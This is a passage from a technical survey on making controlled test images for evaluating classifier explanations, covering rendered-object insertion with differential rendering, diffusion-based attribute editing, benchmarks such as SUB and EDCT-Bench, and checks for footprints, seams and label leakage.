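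Abu Alhaija and colleagues used two fisheye cameras on the roof of their recording car instead of a mirror ball. Each camera covered half of the surroundings, and they joined the two views into a panorama. The panorama only approximates the light falling on a rendered car, because it records the light at the roof of the recording car. For example, a rendered car in the shade of a tree 20 metres ahead would still be lit as if it were on the open road.

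With only one photograph, the experimenter has to infer the lighting. In Karsch's semi-automatic method, the user outlines the visible lamps. The program then renders a rough model of the room and adjusts the position and brightness of each lamp until the rendering matches the photograph. To test the method, Karsch placed a white ball in 20 indoor scenes, took 200 photographs and compared the real ball with a rendered one. The typical error was 0.12 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

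The error in the ball's shading was almost uncorrelated with the error in the lamps' positions (0.034). A misplaced lamp can evidently light the ball about as well as a correctly placed one, since the program optimises how the picture looks. This is fine for photo editing, but the recovered lamp position would be a poor label for the photograph's lighting in a test of explanations.

Other programs use a neural network to predict the whole environment map from one picture. Ganj and colleagues compared three of them on indoor scenes with known lighting. Each network received a view 75° wide, about a fifth of the full circle, and had to predict the rest, including any lamp behind the camera. The table gives two error measures, first for the predicted map and then for a mirror ball rendered with it. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) measures the difference in pixel values, while angular error ignores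 overall brightness.

| Network | Map, angular error | Map, RMSE | Mirror ball, angular error | Mirror ball, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XiheNet | 7.39 | 0.34 | 13.4 | 0.31 |
| StyleLight | 5.81 | 0.25 | 6.78 | 0.51 |
| DiffusionLight | 6.76 | 0.20 | 5.94 | 0.43 |

Each of the three networks has the best score in at least one column. XiheNet has the highest RMSE for the map and the lowest for the mirror ball. The scores also depend on how the experimenters convert brightness for display. Changing one setting of this conversion from 2.2 to 2.6 raised DiffusionLight's RMSE on a mirror object from 0.41 to 0.45. An experimenter can't tell from these scores which network to choose, and Ganj and colleagues recommend looking at the inserted objects as well.

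### Adding shadows and reflections

A rendered car needs a surface to cast its shadow on. The experimenter therefore builds a *local model*, a rough copy of the surfaces near the object, such as a flat patch of road in roughly the right colour. The program renders this model twice, with the object and without it, and applies the change to the photograph. This is *differential rendering*, a technique that Karsch takes from earlier work by Paul Debevec. Let $P$ be the photograph, $R_{\text{with}}$ and $R_{\text{without}}$ the two renderings, and $M$ a mask that is 1 on the object, 0 elsewhere and in between along the object's edge. The final picture is

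$$I = M\,R_{\text{with}} + (1-M)\,\big(P + R_{\text{with}} - R_{\text{without}}\big).$$

On the object, the picture shows the rendering. Everywhere else, it shows the photograph plus the difference that the object makes to the local model. Suppose a point on the road has a brightness of 0.60 in the photograph. In the local model it has 0.50 without the car and 0.35 with it. The final value is

$$0.60 + (0.35 - 0.50) = 0.45,$$

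so the road gets darker and the car has a shadow. If a red car reflects some light onto the road instead, the difference is positive in the red channel and the road takes on a slight red tint.

Copying the rendered value of 0.35 into the photograph would make the whole rendered patch of road stand out from its surroundings, because the local model is too dark. Taking the difference removes most of this error and leaves the photograph unchanged wherever the car has no effect.

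The formula still leaves some error. In the local model, the shadow removes 30% of the light, lowering the road's value from 0.50 to 0.35. If the real road is paler, with a value of 0.60, the shadow should lower it to 0.42, but the formula subtracts 0.15 and gives 0.45, so the shadow is slightly too weak. Real shadows that the model leaves out cause a bigger error. Where a tree already shades the road, the photograph might have a value of 0.10, and the formula gives 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05. The program can only show this as black, although a real car would hardly have darkened that spot. The formula also requires values proportional to the amount of light, as adding lamp pictures in *LightLab* did, so the program has to apply it before compressing the brightness range for display.

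Kluge and Staadt rendered the shadow as a separate, partly transparent layer and laid it over the photograph. They had not modelled the room, and their shadows came out darker than the real ones. They suspected that a cabinet behind the object had reflected light into the real shadow. When they added a virtual wall where the cabinet stood, the rendered shadow became brighter.

### Blur, colour and things in front

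An unprocessed rendering is sharper and cleaner than a photograph. Abu Alhaija and colleagues blurred their cars according to distance, shifted the colours slightly to imitate the fringes a lens produces, and adjusted contrast and colour to match the street. They chose the strength of these effects by trial. Kluge and Staadt photographed a chart of standard colours both with the mirror ball and in front of the background, and used it to match the colour balance of the mirror-ball and background images. If the photograph has visible sensor noise, the object needs similar grain.

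Finally, real objects in front of the inserted object have to hide it. In Karsch's system, users mark a foreground object with a few scribbles, and the program cuts it out and treats it as a flat cutout standing where its lowest point touches the floor. A program with a depth map can instead compare distances pixel by pixel, but errors in the map carry over to the image. In Ganj and colleagues' scenes, the phone's depth readings failed on a shiny laptop screen, so a virtual panel that should have been behind the screen covered it. ZoeDepth missed a large monitor altogether.

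Abu Alhaija and colleagues skipped this step and drew their rendered cars on top of everything in the photograph. This works on an empty stretch of road, but a rendered car can never appear behind a real one.

### Rendered cars as training data

Abu Alhaija and colleagues, whose work Sixt and colleagues cited for their 2022 proposal, used this method to train networks that find cars. They started with 200 street photographs in which people had outlined every real car by hand. They made 20 versions of each photograph, or 4,000 pictures in all, and rendered up to five cars into each picture, using 28 3D models painted in random colours.

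They trained one network to outline each car and another to draw a box around it. For comparison, they also trained each network separately on the 200 original photographs and on Virtual KITTI, a set of about 12,000 fully rendered street scenes. They tested the networks on real photographs from other places. Training on the augmented pictures gave better results in both tasks than training on either comparison set. The table gives the outlining network's average precision, a score that rises when the network finds more cars and makes fewer false detections.

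| Training pictures | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Fully rendered | 42.8% |
| Fully rendered, then real | 48.2% |
| Augmented | 49.7% |
| Fully rendered, then augmented | 51.3% |

Training on the augmented pictures beat training on rendered scenes and then real ones by only 1.5 points. Each score is also an average over the five versions of the network that did best on the test pictures, which inflates all the scores. The augmented pictures still contained the real, hand-outlined cars, so the network never learned from rendered cars alone.

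Making just one augmented version of each photograph brought no improvement over the originals. More versions helped, up to about 20. Adding more than five cars per picture made the results worse, probably because the rendered cars covered up the smaller real ones. Performance also fell when the researchers kept the total at 4,000 pictures but made them from fewer photographs.

They then varied the realism of the pictures one aspect at a time:

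| Aspect | Versions | Effect on outlining cars |
|---|---|---|
| Background | black, random photographs, rendered streets, real streets | real streets best, rendered streets next, black worst |
| Lighting | correct panorama, panorama from elsewhere on the same drive, none | very small |
| Camera effects | with and without blur and colour matching | clearly better with them |
| Placement | anywhere in space, on the ground, on detected road, along hand-drawn tracks | anywhere in space clearly worst, detected road slightly worse than the other two |

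Lighting made little difference, and camera effects mattered more. This is surprising, because reflections do much to make a rendered car look real to a person, while few viewers would notice camera effects. A network that only has to outline cars may not need reflections, but they might matter to a network that has to tell wet paint from dry.

These results all concern how well networks find cars after training. Abu Alhaija and colleagues did not examine why a network detected a particular car or test any explanation method. A picture that is useful for training can still be unsuitable for testing explanations, for instance if the network recognises rendered cars by their unnaturally clean edges.

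### Can people spot the inserted object?

Karsch showed people two pictures of the same scene side by side, one with an inserted object and one with the real object, and asked which looked more realistic. People who can't tell the difference should pick the picture with the inserted object half the time.

To test the semi-automatic method, Karsch photographed five real objects in ten arrangements and built 3D copies of them. Thirty people compared the photographs with insertions lit by lamps that a user had marked, by light from a mirror ball, or by a single lamp near the middle of the ceiling. A later study tested a fully automatic method on ten small objects in three real scenes. Because accurate copies of real objects are hard to make, Karsch also ran a large online study that used complete, highly realistic renderings instead of photographs.

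Kluge and Staadt used 16 real objects, including Lego models, foam blocks and 3D-printed rabbits, all against one background. Participants saw two pictures, which faded after six seconds. As a check on the participants, they included versions with artificially sharp shadows, and people did rate the sharpest as clearly the least realistic.

| Study | Participants | Compared with | Inserted object chosen |
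|---|---|---|---|
| Karsch, user-marked lamps | 30 | photographs | 34% |
| Karsch, mirror ball | same 30 | photographs | 27% |
| Karsch, one ceiling lamp | same 30 | photographs | 17% |
| Karsch, automatic | 30 | photographs | 34% |
| Karsch, automatic, online | 434 | full renderings | 36% |
| Kluge and Staadt, mirror ball | 18, one excluded | photographs | 35% |

The best result in each study is about one third, so people are fooled fairly often but still do better than guessing. Kluge and Staadt found no significant difference between their insertions and the photographs, and concluded that the two are extremely hard to tell apart. But they had so few participants that they could easily have missed a real difference, and their figure is nearly the same as Karsch's.

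The mirror ball did no better than the user-marked lamps in Karsch's study, although it measures the light directly. The difference between 34% and 27% was not significant, and Karsch notes that a visual-effects expert might have got better results with the mirror ball. The single ceiling lamp did significantly worse than both, so some care with lighting helps.

In the online study, people chose the inserted object less often in the outdoor scene (29%) than in indoor ones (38%), which is discouraging for anyone planning to use street photographs. People who failed a short test of perspective and shading chose it 48% of the time. Even those who passed probably didn't check the light precisely. An earlier experiment that Kluge and Staadt cite found that viewers of realistic scenes notice an object is lit from the wrong direction only when the light is off by 30 to 40 degrees.

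These studies used a stricter standard than a test of explanations would need. Participants saw the real object next to the inserted one and were looking for the fake. Someone trying to discover a classifier's bias would not see the two side by side and would be concentrating on the classifier. Such a test depends on whether the inserted object attracts suspicion, as pasted objects can, and none of these studies measured that.

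### What the experimenter would control

In an explanation benchmark, the experimenter would set every attribute of the inserted object: its shape, colour, pose, position and parts. Let $C(a, P)$ be the picture made by inserting an object with attributes $a$ into photograph $P$. An intervention that turns $a$ into $a'$ changes the logit by $f(C(a', P)) - f(C(a, P))$.

Both pictures use the same photograph, so the change in the logit must come from the intervention, including any shadow or reflection that changes with it. This holds even if some of the photograph's contents are unknown.

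Removing the object is even simpler, because the original photograph already shows the scene without it. The effect of the whole object is therefore $f(C(a,P)) - f(P)$. The photograph records what is behind the object, whereas the deletion test leaves a grey hole and inpainting only estimates the background. Parts can be removed in the same way. If the experimenter renders a car without its wheels, the photograph supplies the road behind them, though the shadow has to be recomputed.

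Differential rendering also yields two masks. The first, $M$, covers the object. The second covers the pixels outside $M$ where $R_{\text{with}}$ and $R_{\text{without}}$ differ, which are the object's shadow and reflections. An experimenter could use the second mask to check whether an attribution map highlights the shadow. With $M$ alone, they would count that highlighting as an error.

The experimenter mostly can't control the photograph itself. Nobody has recorded the wetness of the road, the number of people on the pavement or the style of the houses, and nobody can change one of these while keeping the rest. Putting the same car into a different photograph changes the road, the houses, the weather and the light on the car all at once. If the logit falls, the experimenter can tell that the background had an effect, but not which part of it did.

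This limits the biases that an experimenter can plant. Making 80% of the inserted vans red takes one line of code in the sampler, but putting 80% of them on wet roads requires someone to sort the photographs by hand. Photographs of wet roads also tend to include grey skies, umbrellas and headlights, and a classifier might learn to rely on the umbrellas instead of the road. An explanation that marks the umbrellas would then be correct, but the experimenter would score it as wrong because the planned bias was in the road.

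Real objects of the same class can also mask the effect of an inserted one. The photographs that Abu Alhaija and colleagues used already contained cars. If a street has five real cars, adding a sixth may hardly change the logit for "car", so the measured effect would be close to zero even for a network that relies entirely on cars. A benchmark would need photographs without the inserted class, much as Yang and Kim discarded scenes that already contained one of their objects.

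Lighting is a partial exception because, as Karsch points out, the formula for differential rendering can also relight a photograph. If the program makes a lamp brighter in $R_{\text{with}}$ but not in $R_{\text{without}}$, adding the difference brightens the whole scene. For example, if a wall has a value of 0.50 in $R_{\text{without}}$ and 0.60 in $R_{\text{with}}$, its value in the photograph rises from 0.60 to 0.70. But the change is only as accurate as the local model, which must then cover the whole visible scene and usually omits the smaller objects in it. Generative models can change more of a photograph, but it is less certain what else they alter.

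### Compared with cutting and pasting

Pasting a photographed dog into a photographed forest, as in BAM, takes much less work than inserting a rendered one. It doesn't require a 3D model, a mirror ball or knowledge of the camera, and the dog's fur is real. But the dog keeps the pose and lighting of its original photograph, and it casts no shadow on the forest floor. The experimenter can choose the dog's position and size, but can't turn its head or remove a leg and show what was behind it. Sixt and colleagues also object that planting more than one bias in such pictures would be difficult.

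| | Cut-and-paste | Inserted rendering | Full rendering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's pose, colour and parts | fixed by its photograph | set by the experimenter | set by the experimenter |
| Shadows and reflections | missing | computed from a rough model | computed from the whole scene |
| Background | real, mostly unrecorded | real, mostly unrecorded | rendered, fully recorded |
| 3D models needed | none | the object and nearby surfaces | everything in view |

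Insertion makes the seam between object and background harder for people to see but does not remove it. A classifier might still use the seam as a clue, so the experimenter has to check for that separately.

The time needed per picture varies widely. Karsch's automatic method took about five minutes on a laptop to analyse a photograph, then between five minutes and several hours to render the object with accurate light. Ganj and colleagues use a faster, simpler renderer that inserts an object in about 5 milliseconds at a resolution of 640 × 480. The experimenter has to analyse each photograph only once, however many versions of the object they insert.

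Suitable photographs are harder to get than computing time, because most pictures on the internet lack a depth map, a panorama or the camera's position. The 200 street photographs used by Abu Alhaija and colleagues have panoramas and known camera positions. Ganj and colleagues plan to release more than 2,000 phone frames with depth readings and camera positions, though many will be near-duplicates because they come from continuous recordings. An experimenter who wanted scenes such as kitchens, farmyards and beaches would have to take the photographs themselves, using a mirror ball.

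## Using generative models to add realism or change attributes

Given a street photograph and a short instruction, a generative model can attempt to make the street wet, which an experimenter can't do by inserting a rendered car. The tool in *LightLab* changes the lamps in a photograph in a similar way. The same kind of model can also make a plain rendering look like a photograph. In both cases, the model may not produce the attribute value the experimenter requests, whereas a renderer sets that value directly.

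### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most of these generators are *diffusion models*. During training, a program adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a photograph, and a network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture $x_t$, the step number $t$ and a caption $c$, by minimising $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\rVert^2$. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. At every step the network makes one prediction with the caption and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference by a factor $s$:

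$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big).$$

If the prediction for a pixel is 0.2 without the caption and 0.3 with it, $s = 3.5$ gives 0.55. An add-on called ControlNet lets the experimenter specify where things go. It freezes the original network and attaches a trainable copy, which receives a depth map, an edge map or a mask and uses it to steer the frozen network (*GeoTexBuild*, 2025).

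The caption and the maps make a matching image more likely but don't guarantee one. If almost every blue jay in the training photographs had a blue crown, a request for a yellow crown may well produce a blue one.

### A photographic finish for a rendered image

The simplest method is to give a generative model a finished rendering and get back a more photographic version. *A Hybrid Approach for Closing the Sim2real Appearance Gap* (Pasios, 2026) tested two programs this way. FLUX.2 Klein is a diffusion model that follows written instructions, and REGEN is an image-translation network trained to make simulated streets look like a particular collection of photographs. The test images came from game engines and included 2,126 street scenes from Virtual KITTI 2, which copies real recorded drives, and 456 aerial views from the game *Grand Theft Auto V*.

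The table shows how far each set of images is from the real KITTI photographs, measured with CMMD, a score that compares whole sets of images. Lower scores are better.

| Version | Virtual KITTI 2 | *Grand Theft Auto V* |
|---|---|---|
| Original rendering | 3.73 | 6.32 |
| FLUX.2 Klein | 2.49 | 5.67 |
| REGEN | 2.73 | 4.73 |
| FLUX.2 Klein, then REGEN | 1.78 | 3.96 |

To check that the objects had stayed in place, Pasios ran a segmentation network on the street scenes and compared its output with the renderer's masks. The average overlap was 52.2% for the original renderings and 53.4% or 55.9% after both programs had processed them, depending on which photographs REGEN imitated. The programs evidently didn't rearrange the streets, but a network that reaches only about 50% overlap on the original renderings can't reveal small shifts. The network may also do better on images that look more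 like photographs, which would hide the effect of some displaced edges.

The check also does not cover colour or material. FLUX.2 Klein was instructed to keep every object's place and shape, but also to add wear, fingerprints and other imperfections. A classifier could use these details, which the scene description does not record. Pasios found that the model had changed the geometry significantly, although the instruction forbade this. Diffusion models also often add things that are not in the scene, even when guided by depth and edge maps.

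### Editing an attribute directly

In the second use, the experimenter supplies a photograph and an instruction, such as "turn the red pepper into a golden apple", and the model returns an edited photograph. This needs no renderer and works for any object the model can draw, but "golden" doesn't specify an exact color, and the edit may change other things too.

Mun, Nam and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-based Image Editing*, call this *attribute leakage* and distinguish two forms. When someone edits two peppers at once, a green pepper that the instruction never mentioned may turn golden, or one edited pepper may take on the colour meant for the other. They trace much of the problem to the model's text encoder, which pads a short caption to a fixed length with copies of an end marker. The vectors for these markers mix the meanings of all the words, and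 the mixture affects the whole picture.

They tested five methods on 3,000 edits of 20 images and measured how much the picture changed outside the objects to be edited. For four existing methods, the mean squared error was between 0.034 and 0.088, which corresponds to a typical error of roughly 18 to 30% of the brightness range. Their own method brought it down to 0.0014, or about 4%. At each step it copies the background from the original, using a background mask $m$:

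$$\tilde z = m\,z_{\text{original}} + (1-m)\,z_{\text{edited}}.$$

Here $z$ is the compressed version of the picture that the diffusion model works on. The mask also suppresses changes that should happen outside the object, such as the change of colour in a repainted car's reflection. Mun and colleagues also leave out pose changes and the addition or deletion of objects, so their figures provide little information about the edits that a removal test like FunnyBirds needs.

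### Birds with one unusual feature

Researchers have nevertheless used generated images to test explanations, most carefully in *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025). *SUB* tests *concept bottleneck models*, which, like the classifiers tested on PseudoKitchens, explain a classification by the named concepts they predict first, such as "yellow crown". These concepts should describe the bird in the picture, but in ordinary test photographs a model can get them right by recognising the species and giving its usual features. *SUB* therefore uses generated images of familiar species with one feature replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

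Captions alone often failed, so they generated two images together from the same initial noise. One caption asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown, the other for any bird with a yellow crown. At each step, the program averages the two noise predictions wherever they are similar:

$$\bar\epsilon_i = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\epsilon_i^{\text{jay}} + \epsilon_i^{\text{guide}}\big) & \text{if } \big|\epsilon_i^{\text{jay}} - \epsilon_i^{\text{guide}}\big| \le q_\eta,\\[2pt] \epsilon_i^{\text{jay}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

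The threshold $q_\eta$ is the value below which a share $\eta$ of the differences fall. At first $\eta$ is 1 and the program averages everything, so the guide pulls the jay towards a yellow crown. Later $\eta$ falls to 0 and the jay develops without the guide's influence. The researchers then discard the guide image.

They generated 500 images for each combination of species and attribute. A vision-language model answered a multiple-choice question about the attribute in each image, and they kept the 50 images with the most confident correct answers for each combination. People then inspected 40 images per attribute, and the researchers dropped attributes and combinations that came out badly. The final dataset has 38,400 images, covering 33 species, 32 attributes and 768 combinations.

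According to the people's ratings, 98.9% of the labels were correct. This figure is probably a little high, because the same ratings determined which attributes were kept. In another test, volunteers picked the intended attribute from a list 94.0% of the time, though some of the mismatches may have been the volunteers' mistakes. So between about 1% and 6% of the labels may be wrong. They are still much more accurate than the labels in CUB, the collection of bird photographs on which SUB is based. When CUB's species label lists an attribute, the annotations of individual photographs agree with it only 57.5% of the time.

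The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models and for people. The last column covers all concepts in CUB's test photographs.

| Model | New attribute detected | Old attribute rejected | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, parts trained independently | 40.8 | 51.6 | 96.7 |
| Bottleneck, parts trained jointly | 34.3 | 54.0 | 96.9 |
| Bottleneck, one network per concept | 0.4 | 100.0 | 79.4 |
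| Concept embedding model | 45.7 | 87.2 | 81.3 |
| People | 94.0 | 96.8 | 82.5 |

Every model detected the new attribute in less than half the images. The independently trained model still predicted the old attribute in about half the images, as expected if it infers features from the species. The network-per-concept model's perfect score in the second column means little, because the model almost never predicted the new attribute either and probably predicts "absent" for nearly everything.

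Part of the drop could come from the images looking generated. Bader and colleagues chose species that a classifier trained on photographs recognised in every one of 20 generated images, so the birds can't look entirely unfamiliar to the classifier. But their main results compare altered generated birds with real photographs, and a comparison with generated birds that have their usual features would be fairer. SUB also contains no paired images, since every picture shows an altered bird, so an experimenter can check whether a predicted concept matches the picture but can't measure how much the yellow crown changed the logit.

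### Editing what an explanation mentions

Vision-language models can explain their answers in words, and an image editor can change whatever the explanation mentions. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) did this for 300 pairs of images and questions. In one case, a model identified a racket and cited its strings as the reason. After the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and cited the strings again.

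The model may keep its answer if other evidence still supports it, but its new explanation must not rely on something the edit removed. The score is the share of edits after which a language model judges both the answer and the explanation consistent with the new picture. The best of six models, all from 2025 or earlier, was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.60. A model could fail because its original explanation was false or because it overlooked the edit, and the score doesn't separate the two.

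A program checks each edit by finding the target object's mask and counting changed pixels. It accepts the edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the mask and fewer than 30% of those outside it changed. A failed edit gets one retry, and the researchers exclude it if it fails again. On a sample of 128 edits, the program agreed with one human annotator 89.8% of the time and with the other 95.3% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other 86.7% of the time.

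The program is thus about as reliable as a person at deciding whether an edit worked. Its standard is lenient, though, because it allows almost a third of the background to change. Such changes may not matter for a question about a racket, but they would make a comparison of logits unreliable. Replacing the language model that selects the concepts and judges the answers lowered Gemini's score from 0.61 to 0.53, while replacing the image editor changed it by only 0.01.

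### Generated examples of a concept

TCAV, the concept-based method that did well in BAM, needs example pictures to learn a direction for each concept. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether generated pictures could replace photographs. For each of 41 concepts, they made 200 pictures with each of three generators, then used an extension of TCAV to compare the resulting directions in four classifiers.

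The cosine similarity between the directions from generated pictures and those from photographs averaged only 0.54 to 0.59. It varied widely between concepts, and with the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 it was 0.89 for "cloister" and 0.28 for "cast iron". The generated pictures of a concept also resembled one another more than the photographs did, so they probably missed some of its variety.

The researchers then used an image editor to remove concepts from 2,100 ImageNet pictures, such as the grass around a golf ball. The concept's measured importance fell by 0.031 on average with directions learned from photographs, and by 0.013 to 0.016 with directions learned from generated pictures. An explanation can therefore change with the source of the example pictures, even when the classifier and the concept's name stay the same.

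The removals were verified by checking whether larger falls in importance went with larger falls in class probability, and the rank correlation was 0.656. This check gives no error rate for the edits, and it relies on the explanation method under study. An edit that damaged the golf ball as well as the grass could lower both importance and class probability, which would strengthen the correlation even though the edit was faulty.

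*CoSy* (2024) uses generated pictures to test verbal descriptions of what single units in a network respond to. To test the description "striped fur", it generates pictures of striped fur and calculates how often they activate the unit more strongly than random photographs do. *LINE* (2026) still uses this test. Because the test compares generated pictures with real ones, a wrong description could look right if the unit responds to some texture typical of generated images.

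### Cheap pictures and uncertain labels

Generated images cost little. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports paying $310.40, or 8 cents each, for 3,880 images used to verify suspected biases in vision-language models. Astolfi and colleagues paid about $150 for roughly 10,000 generated and edited images. Neither project had to find 3D models, and a generator can draw a cloister or a waffle iron as easily as a car.

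Selection raises the cost. If Bader and colleagues generated the full 500 images for all 1,485 of their candidate combinations, they made about 742,500 images to keep 38,400. At 8 cents each, those images would cost about $59,000. Selection also favours attributes conspicuous enough for another model to recognise with confidence, so a benchmark built this way may contain few subtle ones.

A few wrong labels don't undermine SUB's main result, because the gap between models and people is almost 50 points. They would matter when ranking explanation methods that differ by two or three points. Leakage is a bigger problem when measuring effects. Suppose editing a bird's crown lowers the logit by 2.0, but 0.5 of this comes from an unnoticed change in the foliage. The experimenter would credit the whole 2.0 to the crown and penalize an attribution map that correctly included the foliage.

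Another option is to build a known dependence into the model. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) introduces 130 vision models deliberately made to depend on particular attributes, in 18 categories. The experimenter then knows what each model relies on, even if the test images are imperfect.

### Geometry from a renderer, appearance from a generator

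Combining a renderer with a diffusion model keeps some of the exact ground truth. The renderer arranges the scene and exports masks, depth or edges, and the diffusion model generates an image that fits them. *A Scalable Pipeline Combining Procedural 3D Graphics and Guided Diffusion* uses Stable Diffusion XL to generate images from its procedural mushroom beds, so nobody has to configure realistic lights, materials or textures, although the researchers had to caption every training image by hand. 3D-DST, an earlier method described in *AC3S* (2026), renders 3D models from many viewpoints and passes their edges to ControlNet, and the resulting images keep the 3D labels.

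The results depend on which of the renderer's outputs the generator receives. *NeuralSRender* (2026) converted scenes from the driving simulator CARLA into more realistic video, trained networks on that video and tested them on real photographs. The table gives average precision for detecting objects and mean overlap for segmenting the scene.

| Training images | Detection | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
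| Original renderings | 16.7 | 32.4 |
| Generated from depth only | 14.7 | 37.4 |
| Generated from edges only | 17.1 | 35.2 |
| Generated from surface colour only | 18.8 | 37.6 |
| Full method | 19.4 | 40.8 |

With depth alone, the detector did worse than with the original renderings. These pipelines all produce training data, and none of the results come from testing explanations.

In such a test, some attributes would stay more accurate than others. The masks, positions and poses should stay roughly right if the generator follows the depth and edges closely. Colour is known only if the generator receives it as input and reproduces it. In the mushroom pipeline, the generator also determines the lighting, so the experimenter has no recorded value for it.

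Paired images are harder, because if the renderer removes a bird's wing and the generator then produces the two versions separately, the leaves behind the bird may differ as well. Starting from the same noise with the same caption should reduce such differences but can't rule them out. The experimenter could also copy the background from the first image into the second, as Mun and colleagues do, but use the renderer's masks to exclude both the bird and its shadow, so that the shadow can still change. Any remaining leakage would then be confined to the bird and its shadow, where the experimenter could check for it with an observer network like the one used for Two4Two.

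## Checking that each attribute is controlled and that the model uses it

Any score computed from controlled images depends on two assumptions: that paired images differ only where the experimenter intended, and that the trained model relies on the attribute the experimenter biased. Generative edits can violate the first assumption by accident. Accurate rendering can also make it hard to meet, because objects in a realistic scene affect one another's appearance. For example, a red mug tints the white table it stands on, and replacing the kitchen around it with a garden changes the light on the mug.

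### Subtracting one image from the other

To see everything that an intervention changed, the experimenter can subtract one image from the other. Miao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ROSE*, did this with 16,678 pairs of six-second videos, which they rendered in Unreal Engine once with an object visible and once with it hidden. If $x_p$ and $x'_p$ are the colours of pixel $p$ in the two versions, their difference mask is

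$$D_p = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \lVert x_p - x'_p \rVert_2 > \delta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with a threshold $\delta$ of 0.09. They used the masks to train a program that removes objects from videos, not to test explanations, but the same subtraction works for any attribute. The area it marks is the attribute's *footprint*.

An object often changes the image outside its mask. *EffectLearner* (2026), another paper on object removal, lists the effects to look for: shadows, reflections, light that the object emits or blocks, distortion through transparent material, duplicates in mirrors, and physical traces such as ripples and smoke.

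Some of these effects are large. Miao and colleagues compared the output of several removal programs with the true rendering of the scene without the object. Their score, PSNR, falls by 10 when the mean squared error grows tenfold. ProPainter, a program that fills in only the object's mask, scored 32.0 for objects with little effect on their surroundings, 23.4 for light sources and 22.1 for objects reflected in mirrors. Its mean squared error was about ten times as large for objects reflected in mirrors as for objects with little effect on their surroundings, though the scenes also differed. *BeyondMasks* (2026) found that many removal programs still leave an object's shadow or reflection behind when they erase the object.

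*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) widens its object masks by 3 pixels to allow for edge detection, but a margin like this would not cover the object's reflection in a distant mirror.

The footprint also depends on the threshold. Suppose a red mug changes a patch of table from (0.80, 0.80, 0.80) to (0.84, 0.79, 0.79) in red, green and blue. The distance between the two colours is $\sqrt{0.04^2 + 0.01^2 + 0.01^2} \approx 0.042$, so a threshold of 0.09 would leave the patch out of the footprint, even though a network could use a faint tint that covers thousands of pixels.

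A footprint shows where the evidence could be, but not whether the network uses it. To test whether the network uses the tint on the table, the experimenter can make a hybrid image that combines the mug's pixels from the red version with all other pixels from the blue version. If the hybrid's logit matches that of the red version, the tint probably makes no difference. The hybrid is physically impossible, but it should look almost like an ordinary rendering because the tint is so faint.

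Changing the background may also change the light on the object, so the footprint may include the object itself. The experimenter can keep the old light on the mug so that only the background's pixels change, but the mug will then look out of place. If the experimenter lets the light change instead, the measured effect of the background includes the effect of its light. A correct map may then mark the mug, and the mask has to allow for that.

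Real photographs can provide footprints too. For *ObjectDrop* (Winter, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), photographers took 2,500 pairs of pictures with the camera on a tripod, one before and one after removing an object. An experimenter could use such pairs to check whether rendered shadows and reflections spread as far as real ones. The method is expensive, though, and doesn't work for objects too big or heavy to move.

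### Edges that give the object away

Inserting an object can also leave a seam around it, which the scene description doesn't record. Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017), in *Cut, Paste and Learn*, cut household products out of photographs, pasted them into photographs of rooms and trained a detector on the results. They tested it on real kitchens. The table shows the detector's average precision for each way of blending the edges.

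| Blending in the training pictures | Average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 65.9 |
| Gaussian blur | 68.9 |
| Poisson blending | 58.4 |
| Several kinds | 72.4 |
| Several kinds, repeated on identical scenes | 73.7 |

The detector trained on images with raw edges had apparently learned, in part, to find seams instead of products. *DeePaste* (2021) reports that Poisson blending often hides large parts of the object, which may explain why it gave the worst result even though it smooths the edges.

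Dwibedi and colleagues were testing training data and did not run any explanation methods. If every picture in an explanation benchmark contains an inserted object, the network can use a seam to locate the object but not to identify its class. The seam becomes a clue to the class if the experimenter renders the mugs but photographs the bowls, or if red objects have more visible edges than blue ones.

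Varying the blending independently of the class makes the seam less useful as a clue. Dwibedi and colleagues gained most from mixing several kinds of blending. Repeating the same scenes with different blending added only another 1.3 points.

### Placebo pairs and leaked labels

In a *placebo pair*, the two images differ only in something that should not matter. The simplest kind is the same scene rendered twice with different random noise. For inserted objects, the experimenter can also change only the blending. Some predictions will flip anyway, and the flip rate is an estimate of what to expect from an attribute with no real effect. Placebo pairs also help set the footprint threshold, which should be just above the pixel differences that render noise produces.

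Explanation benchmarks don't seem to report placebo pairs. The nearest equivalent is changing the attributes in Two4Two that were unrelated to the class, which still flipped about 3% of predictions. But bending an animal, one of these changes, alters the image much more than the new noise in a placebo pair does, so this baseline is less strict.

Placebo pairs can miss a clue that is the same in every picture of a class. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) planted such a clue by adding one faint noise pattern to pictures of one class and a different pattern to pictures of the other. An experimenter could accidentally introduce one by rendering all the mugs with one random seed and all the bowls with another, because the noise in each class might then share a pattern.

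Other leaks are easier to perceive but still easy to overlook. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) mentions an audio dataset in which the length of a recording's opening silence helps predict whether the speech is fake. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives an example of a network that told stars from moons by their position in the picture. Its performance fell to random guessing once position no longer predicted the class.

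To look for leaks, the experimenter can train a separate test classifier to predict the label from regions that should contain no information about it. With mugs and bowls, the experimenter covers the object in every picture and checks whether the classifier scores above 50%. On 1,000 new pictures, a classifier that guesses at random will score between about 46.9% and 53.1% in 95% of cases. Hesse and colleagues made a similar check when they removed all five parts from their birds.

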